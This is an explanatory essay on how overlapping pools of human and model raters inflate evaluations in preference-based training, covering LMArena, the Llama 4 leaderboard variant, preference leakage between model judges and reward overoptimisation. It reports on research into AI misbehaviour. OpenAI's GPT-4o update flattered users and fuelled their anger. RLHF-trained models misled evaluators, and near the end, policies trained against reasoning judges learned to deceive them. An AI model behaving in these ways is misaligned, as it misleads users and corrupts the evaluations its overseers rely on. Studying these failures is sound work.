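*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether a model can become fitted to a rating format even when the raters change. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then judged the answers in two formats. In one, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, which the researchers call ranking, it compared two answers and chose one or called a tie.

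The researchers trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 rankings, all from a language model. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, again by rating or by ranking. The raters therefore always differed between training and evaluation, but the format was sometimes the same. The table shows how many percentage points this selection added to Alpaca's win rate.

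| | People ranked the answers | People rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on rankings | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |

A developer who evaluated only by ranking would conclude that training on rankings doubles the improvement, while one who evaluated only by rating would see almost no difference. The average gain was 8.1 points when the training and evaluation formats matched and 4.8 when they didn't.

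The evidence from people is weaker than these figures suggest, because the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. The ranking-trained model led by 5.9 points in one format and trailed by 0.7 in the other, a swing of 6.6 points. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 2.1 points, so the swing would have a standard error of up to 4.3 points if the four win rates were independent.

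The two reward models also differed in training method, which might have caused the swing. One predicted each rating directly, while the other learned from pairs by the Bradley-Terry method. To test this, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into rankings, discarded the ties and trained both reward models by Bradley-Terry. The win rates below come from a different type of reward model than the first experiment used.

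| | Evaluated by ranking | Evaluated by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on rankings | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Reward model trained on converted ratings | 45% | 46% |

In this control, each reward model still did better when the evaluation format matched the original format of its training data, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because the swing was 6.3 points here, compared with 9.1 when the same type of reward model learned the ratings directly. The control also doesn't remove another difference between the formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings produced more ties than its rankings, and the researchers had to discard more of them. The control's figures match those from a test that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, so people probably did not take part. If they didn't, the control doesn't show that the effect carries over from a model's judgements to human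 ones.

The effect was smaller when the researchers trained Alpaca on the selected answers and had it write one answer to each instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements then swung by 2.3 points.

### Why the formats disagree

One group of 13 people rated 500 pairs, and a different group of 13 ranked the same pairs. The ratings and rankings disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. On 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on 14% the two formats produced opposite winners. Because different people used each format, the 59.4% reflects ordinary disagreement between people as well as the effect of format.

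Bansal and colleagues separately measured how often one person's rankings matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and rankings agreed about 63% of the time. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because the second compares two groups' combined verdicts, which should reduce random error. Even so, the 59.4% figure does not show that changing the format caused more disagreement than changing the people would have.

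GPT-3.5-Turbo provides a cleaner test because the same model judged in both formats. Its ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs and favored opposite answers on 9%. Again, most of the disagreement came from ties. The model rated many answers 5 or 6, so two answers often tied even when it preferred one in a direct comparison.

Raters' explanations suggest a further reason, which is that rules don't help people choose between two answers that both break them. One instruction asked for a question of 15 to 30 words with a single blank, and the answer had to be the first of two people. Neither of Alpaca's answers complied. People who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules, and gave the long second answer an average of about 2 out of 7 and the first about 4. Two of the three people who compared the answers side by side preferred the second, one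 of them because it was less boring. The paper's summary, however, says that raters generally reward density when they score answers separately and accuracy when they compare pairs, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Language models used as judges can also respond differently to the two formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), assertive, wordy and flattering answers swayed model judges more in direct comparisons than in separate scoring. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that two speech-judging models' scores for individual items correlated only weakly (about 0.10 and 0.14) with their choices between pairs. If people respond similarly, some biases shared by old and new raters will affect a win rate more than an average score.

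A model doesn't always have an advantage when its training and evaluation labels were collected by the same procedure. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of one task, in which they marked 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One version asked about both on a single screen. The others separated the questions and varied their order. The share of labels for hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the versions.

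The researchers trained BERT classifiers on each version's labels and tested them on every version. The test version affected the scores, but the classifiers did no better on the version they were trained on. Because the researchers split the data by tweet, the same annotators could have labeled both the training and test data when the versions matched, yet even then there was no visible advantage.

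Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. All five of Kern and colleagues' versions asked annotators to judge one tweet at a time, whereas Bansal and colleagues' change from rating to ranking altered what raters compared an answer with. Bansal and colleagues also selected the best of 64 answers, which can turn a slight preference in the training data into a consistent feature of the output. Kern and colleagues' classifiers only labelled tweets, so there was no such selection.

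### Instructions and screening

The examples in instructions can create a shared habit. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading a few samples. In the average dataset, 73% of the samples followed one pattern of words, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions. In one dataset about the duration of events, every sample contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected questions for two datasets without showing workers any samples, the main pattern was much less common.

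The patterns were about equally frequent in the training and test data, so a model could benefit from learning them. Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on six of the datasets and compared its scores on questions with and without the pattern. The smaller version averaged 53.2 on questions that followed the pattern and 48.0 on the rest, while the larger version averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Some of the gap may exist because unusual questions can be harder, and both models are old. But an annotator-disjoint split could not have removed the patterns, because the new annotators would have read the same samples.

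Raters who only judge answers also receive instructions, and these can change what they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked two groups of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. One group first checked each answer for a list of errors, and its overall ratings were more closely related to those errors than the other group's were. The researchers attribute this to the checklist, but part of the difference may arise because the first group supplied both the ratings and the error labels, while the second group's ratings were compared with other people's labels.

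If new raters evaluate a model with the same checklist that the training raters used, both groups will tend to overlook whatever the checklist omits. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the human raters followed the same guidelines on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, so they shared part of their procedure even when the format changed.

Screening can produce a similar overlap between pools. A test of agreement with the researchers, like the one OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors, favours applicants who share the researchers' taste. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose applicants vary in how much they like cautious answers, and this liking has a correlation of 0.3 with their score on the screening test because the researchers like caution too. A developer who hires the top quarter of applicants will select people whose test scores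 are on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their liking for caution will then be higher by

$$0.3 \times 1.27 \approx 0.38$$

standard deviations. A second pool that passes the same test will shift by the same amount, so comparing the pools will not reveal it. By contrast, the average taste of 40 people chosen at random has a standard error of only $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16 standard deviations. In this example, the preference introduced by screening is more than twice as large as the accidental differences that a second pool could detect.

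OpenAI's held-out raters did not take the screening test, so their judgements could reveal preferences that the test had introduced. Bansal and colleagues showed their crowdworkers a few solved examples before a qualification stage, but did not measure how this affected the workers' judgements. The size of screening's effect is therefore still unknown, and measuring it would require randomly assigning applicants to pools with and without the test.

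### Mistakes that most raters make

Some biases would probably remain even if a developer changed the format, instructions and screening. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave language models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively, or no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

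| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

According to the crowdworkers, changing from a cautious to an assertive style reduced factual errors by more than two thirds, but the researchers' figures suggest that it nearly doubled them. If a second group of crowdworkers responds to tone in the same way, their ratings will confirm the first group's mistake.

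The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between the error rates of 12.5% for cautious answers and 24.6% for assertive ones could be chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why they found errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers while the crowdworkers found them in only 2%. The researchers knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

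The researchers told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error. Many probably relied on their general impression. In another test, the researchers showed workers an answer to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also rated it less factual, even though its accuracy did not depend on the prompt.

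Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This correlation need not be a bias, because better answers may deserve more confidence. However, Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality.

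In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited new evaluators and found that they accepted more wrong answers from models after the models were trained on human feedback.

Expectations can also bias old and new raters in the same direction. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person first saw a page that described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had seen a modest one. The difference narrowed after three tasks but did not disappear.

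The researchers conclude that public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as capability, which goes further than their experiment supports. Each participant used one named model, whereas a blind comparison hides the names of both models. The result applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and other evaluations where people know which model they are using. If a developer tells every rater that a new version is better, recruiting new raters will not remove the effect of that expectation.

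### Checks that reach shared bias

To detect a bias that every available rater has, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what raters prefer. One option is to test the model on problems with verified answers, ask raters whether the model's answers are correct, and compare their approval with the model's true accuracy. Suppose that verified accuracy rises by 2 points between two versions of a model and raters' approval rises by 10. The other 8 points reflect a change in how raters judge the answers, whether the raters are old or new.

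Verifying the answers takes time and has to be done before any model is tested. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and reading questions that three to five people had answered without a time limit. The method also leaves out much of what people want from an assistant. There is no verified answer for how warm a condolence letter should be, and a model may improve on checkable questions without improving on others. Automatic tests can miss errors, so a developer still has to check the tests.

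Experts can judge a wider range of answers if they have enough time and the right tools. Two small examples are the researchers' review of factual errors and the earlier comparison in which professional translators noticed errors that crowd workers had missed. For a fair test, the experts should look up each claim without knowing which model made it, and record errors separately from their overall preference. Otherwise a pleasing answer may influence them as it does other raters.

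The expert time needed rises quickly with precision. With 57 answers, an error rate of 24.6% has a standard error of 5.7 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 460 answers for each model, or 115 hours if an expert needs 15 minutes per answer. Wen and colleagues consider expert evaluation without time limits too expensive for large-scale use. Experts can also share a bias, for example if they all trained in the same tradition, and deliberating longer does not make them right on matters of taste.

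A developer can also measure what people achieve with a model. Morabito and colleagues had participants submit an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms, then scored the quality of each submission. Scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's actual capability. The description of the model that people read made no statistically significant difference, although the reported figures allow for an effect of up to about 0.39 standard deviations in favour of inflated descriptions. Performance on the tasks also did not predict how people's opinion of the model changed. Asking users whether a model helped them is therefore a poor substitute for examining their work, and this also matters when developers use approval as a training signal.

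This kind of trial needs many people because their own skill affects the results. The steps in capability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-5 were large, but two versions of the same assistant might differ by only 0.1 standard deviations in the quality of users' work. A developer would need about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

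Someone also has to score the work, which can bring shared bias back. GPT-5 scored the submissions in this study, and its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.30, about as well as different people's scores correlated with each other. An outcome such as whether a program still runs after a month would depend less on opinion, but it takes longer to observe and has more possible causes. Morabito and colleagues followed each person for only one session, which was too short to show whether the model's help had lasting value.

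## Public votes and user feedback used to train and to score

A developer who hires raters can reserve some of them for evaluation. Developers also use ratings from people they never recruited or screened, such as visitors to public voting sites and users of their own products. These people's ratings can be used to train a model and can also determine how good it appears to be.

The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which a group of university researchers called LMSYS launched in 2023. It later became LMArena and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models without seeing their names, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and converts each model's estimated strength $\beta$ into a score:

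$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

On this scale, voters should choose a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the main critique of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that a score based on $n$ votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

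### How votes and prompts reach developers

A developer that hosts a model receives the prompts the site sends to that model. The site keeps the votes, which come later, but developers have had other ways to get them. Under the policy LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024, a developer testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Cohere obtained 43,729 past comparisons involving its public models, with the conversations. The site has also published datasets of votes that anyone can use.

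Larger developers collect more of this material because their models take part in more comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. For example, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

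Neither a developer nor an outside researcher can divide LMArena's voters into separate groups for training and evaluation. LMArena tells visitors that the conversations and votes it shares are anonymous and never linked to the people who contributed them. A developer could train on votes cast before a certain date and evaluate on later ones, but regular visitors would contribute to both sets. LMArena limits votes per IP address, so it could try to divide voters by address, but the division would be rough because people share and change addresses.

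Even a perfect division of voters into training and scoring halves might reveal little. When about 32 people had supplied the training data, InstructGPT's reward models predicted unseen raters' choices 2.8 percentage points less accurately than those people's choices. With many thousands of voters, no individual's taste counts for much, and a model can learn mainly what the voters have in common. Other visitors to the same site probably share that taste, so $\rho$ would be close to 1 and both halves would show the same inflated gain. A comparison with people who don't visit the site would be more informative. Arena users are disproportionately software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 arena conversations in which dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

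### Fine-tuning on arena data

To estimate how much arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. The training mixtures were 0%, 30% and 70% arena data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic subjects.

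| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific to the arena and may reflect overfitting.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the model learned the voters' taste. The arena data changed the prompts as well as the answers, so the model got more practice at the kinds of question in the test. That practice may have made its answers better by anyone's standard. Visitors often repeat questions, so the training data may also have included near-copies of test prompts, and familiarity with those could have helped the model.

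It isn't clear that the votes played any part in training. The researchers describe the arena data as samples from arena comparisons and don't mention using the votes to select the better answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whatever answers are in its training set, so if losing answers were included, the data would have contained little information about what voters prefer.

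No voters judged the results either. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate people's preferences in a controlled setting. They cite earlier work in which model judges' choices correlated with human ones, and a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and arena rankings. But neither correlation shows that voters would see the same improvement in a model trained on arena data. OpenAI's models had also taken part in many arena comparisons, so imitating arena answers might have moved the Cohere model towards a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

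The MMLU results are also inconclusive, because a model can learn to write clearer answers without learning more facts. Accuracy was also lowest with 30% arena data rather than 70%, so it did not fall steadily as the arena's share grew.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a static test with a model judge and no human labels, so its results don't carry over to the arena. This is a fair objection to the claimed gain, but the effect on real votes remains unmeasured. Singh and colleagues think their experiment underestimates the benefit, because large developers have much more arena data than the experiment used. Isolating the effect of the raters would require a crossed design, with arena voters as one of the two rater pools.

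### Choosing a model by its private votes

A developer can privately test several variants on the arena and release the one that voters like best, which is the same kind of selection as in the earlier example of ten checkpoints. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues repeatedly asked anonymous models on the site who had trained them. They attributed 27 of the models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google.

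How much this raises a score depends on how much the variants differ in quality. If 50 variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, the luckiest should score about 14 points above its true level, since the highest of 50 normal draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points, and Singh and colleagues' formula, which uses an upper bound for the maximum, gives 17.7. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck adds, and LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this effect.

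They disagree about variants that truly differ in their appeal to voters. In one example, Singh and colleagues assume that the variants' true arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 50 variants would then appear about 47 points above average. Only about 4 of those points would be luck, and the other 43 would remain however many new votes were collected.

The 43-point gain combines quality, shared bias and the arena voters' own taste, and more votes from the same population can't separate the three. LMArena, however, holds that a lasting gain of this sort must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

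The real size of the effect is unknown. The 20-point spread is an assumption, and LMArena says the researchers also chose the variance in their main simulation arbitrarily. The researchers also summarize that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Their small test on the live site supports only part of the argument. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. If the reported margins are 95% intervals, that 38-point gap has a standard error of about 17, so the versions probably did differ in appeal to voters.

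### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score from a different version of the model than the one it released. Its launch announcement gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

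LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when the site added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had been experimenting with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones.

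The episode shows that the same voters can rank two versions of one model far apart. It doesn't show how Meta produced the difference. Meta might have trained the variant on arena votes, trained it on other people's preferences or picked it from many private candidates. The ranks also don't show how much of the difference was specific to arena voters, because people elsewhere may like long, cheerful answers too.

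### Changes to the site's rules

Fitting a model to arena voters is a problem only if their preferences differ from those of the model's intended users. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) reports that the organisers argue access to arena data is good because it helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. He proposes releasing all the data to give every developer the same opportunity. This would make the competition fairer, but it would also let every developer fit its models to the voters who rank them.

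The site has instead changed how it lists models. In its reply to the critique, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The policy it published in September 2025 is broader in one respect, because it marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the site has "enough" new votes.

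Under the policy of April 2026, Arena still lets developers test multiple private variants, subject to capacity, and shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. It also lets a developer put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. The requirement for fresh votes still corrects only for luck.

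Arena also says that its scoring can include additional features to control for style. Adjusting for length, for example, could remove part of a wordy model's advantage. However, the scoring can correct only for features that someone has measured, and flattery is harder to count than words or emoticons. Small preferences can matter at the top of the leaderboard. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader in one arena dataset by reversing 3 carefully chosen votes out of 57,477.

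Arena may now have its own reason to train on the votes. *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a market-research profile by Sacra, reports that the votes help train Max, a product that sends each request to a suitable model. If Arena also evaluates Max with votes from the same site, it will face the same problem as the developers it ranks, because votes from one group of users will be used both to train and to score the product.

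### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

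ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on these marks to reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

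Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. These tests track measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update, and OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good too. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy.

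Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Training and evaluation therefore drew on the same population and partly on the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up for agreement as well as usefulness, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change will look like an improvement in an A/B test that counts them. However, most of the testers had probably contributed little or nothing to the training signal, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and only a small number took part in the test. Excluding those who had contributed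 would hardly have changed the result.

Most people may also like agreement, in which case this preference is part of the shared bias, $h$, rather than particular to ChatGPT users. Hired raters who saw one answer at a time might have approved of the update too. The expert testers spent a long time with each model and judged it against OpenAI's written principles for model behavior, so their doubts can't be attributed only to their being different people from the users. OpenAI also doesn't say how often experts have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless.

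The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback without considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. User feedback also helped expose the problem after release, so a longer or larger test with the same population might have caught it.

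OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback. Those volunteers could describe problems that thumbs-up ratings don't record, but they would still be ChatGPT users, and probably more enthusiastic than most.

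## Language models as raters in both roles

It is hard to change a human rater's role without changing anything else. InstructGPT's held-out raters, for example, differed from the training contractors in screening as well as in role. Language models avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers can use one model to supply training data for a student model and to judge that student and others under fixed instructions, then repeat the procedure with a second model. Most studies of human raters lack this crossed design.

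### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B, a smaller model, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They chose versions of these student models with no earlier training on instructions, which might have included other models' answers. The models that had written the training data then judged which student in each pair better answered questions from ArenaHard and from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions.

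The researchers call it preference leakage when a judge model's preferences reach a student model through its training data and raise the student's score from that judge or a related one. The win rates below are for two Mistral students on AlpacaEval.

| | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini judges | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge named its own student the winner. Averaged over both judges, GPT-4o's student won 45.95% of the time and Gemini's won 54.05%. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge rated its own student above that average, as a proportion of the average, and takes the mean:

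$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right)=18.4\%$$

When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the change in win rate when one judge replaces the other. Here that change is 18.3 points. Both judges see the same answers, so the answers' quality and the judges' shared bias cancel out, leaving the difference in their preferences. The score combines GPT-4o's preference for its student with Gemini's preference for its own, so it can't show which is stronger. To find out, the researchers had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with the majority verdicts of these three people, Gemini favoured its students most and LLaMA least, though 100 questions give only a rough ordering.

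| Judges and generators | Mistral-7B, ArenaHard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen-2.5-14B, ArenaHard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA show that the method doesn't automatically produce a positive score. A model can supply a student's training data and then judge that student without favouring it over one trained on another model's data. But these scores don't rule out inflation. If GPT-4o and LLaMA had the same preferences, each would overrate both students in a comparison with an unrelated model, and the overrating would cancel when the two students were compared with each other.

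Shared taste is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues later added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a generator and judge. With Mistral students, the average score over both tests was 10.4% for the GPT-4o and Claude pair but −3.5% for the LLaMA and Claude pair. If GPT-4o and LLaMA were interchangeable, those two scores should have been similar.

Three repeated runs gave nearly the same results, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less. Rewording the judges' instructions changed the scores more. On ArenaHard, it raised the Mistral score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and LLaMA from −1.5% to 4.5%. The large effects therefore look real, but their exact size depends on the prompt.

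### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Li and colleagues studied the causes mainly in the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair had the highest average score of the Mistral pairs, so the figures below are higher than they would be for a typical pair.

The score rose with the share of training data that came from the judge. The researchers replaced part of each student's data with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models, keeping 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the original. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

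The average score depended heavily on the training method. Training the student to imitate the generator's answers gave 23.6%. In another version, the student first learned from human-written answers, and the generator then only chose between pairs of answers. Training the student on these choices by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the chosen answers without a separate reward model, gave 5.2%. Showing an untrained student four of the generator's answers as examples gave −2.7%.

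The 5.2% result is the closest comparison to human raters who judge answers without writing any. It fits the earlier point that a choice between two answers reveals much less about a rater than a written answer does. However, the experiment used one round of training and, unlike WebGPT, did not select the best of many answers, so stronger optimisation might pass on more of the judge's preferences.

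Changing the judge to a relative of the generator weakened the effect by different amounts.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
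| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the researchers used a student's answers to train a new student. The original judge's preferences carried over almost undiminished, so a developer would have to trace training data back through several models to be sure that a judge is unrelated. Older judges might have scored low partly because their judgement is weaker. A judge that chooses more randomly gives every student a win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the score even if its preferences are the same.

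Style seems to account for some of the effect. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. But having one model rewrite all the answers may also have made them more alike in other ways, which would give the judges less to disagree about.

The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, and were right at most 53% of the time on a yes-or-no or two-way choice. A BERT classifier trained for the task identified the correct student out of three 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge to identify its student's answers is therefore a poor check for preference leakage. Instructing the judge to be impartial did not help in a separate test on human-labelled comparisons.

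The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a version of GPT-4 as its judge, and three Vicuna models, which had been trained on OpenAI models' outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than on LMArena. This difference could easily have another cause, since it comes from only three models and the leaderboards differ in many other ways.

### One model as the true rater

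Researchers had used models as raters for both training and evaluation before anyone measured preference leakage, usually to save money on human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers. They used 100,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, holding back a tenth for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

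The proxy's scores kept rising after the gold model's had begun to fall. For selection of the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Moving from the best of 16 answers to the best of 1,000 raises $d$ from about 1.35 to 2.43, so the gain term grows 1.8 times and the loss term 3.2 times. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more labels made the decline slower.

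This decline is overoptimisation against a proxy, which differs from same-pool inflation. The gold model supplied the training labels and also scored the results, so any quirk in its scoring counted as correct. The gap between the proxy and the gold model measures only how poorly the proxy reproduces the gold model's scoring. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between raters' labels and what people want.

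They also warned that their formulas might fail once models could manipulate a proxy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something like this with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the true rater and trained smaller Qwen3 models on its scores to serve as judges during policy training. Judges that gave a score directly produced the familiar rise and fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring led to policies that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly, even on new prompts.

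When the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the judge rather than to answer well. Evaluating with a different judge did not expose the problem. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, preferred one such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard. GPT-4.1 shared the weakness that the policy exploited. Since OpenAI made both judges, the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have done better.

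### Simulated pools of raters

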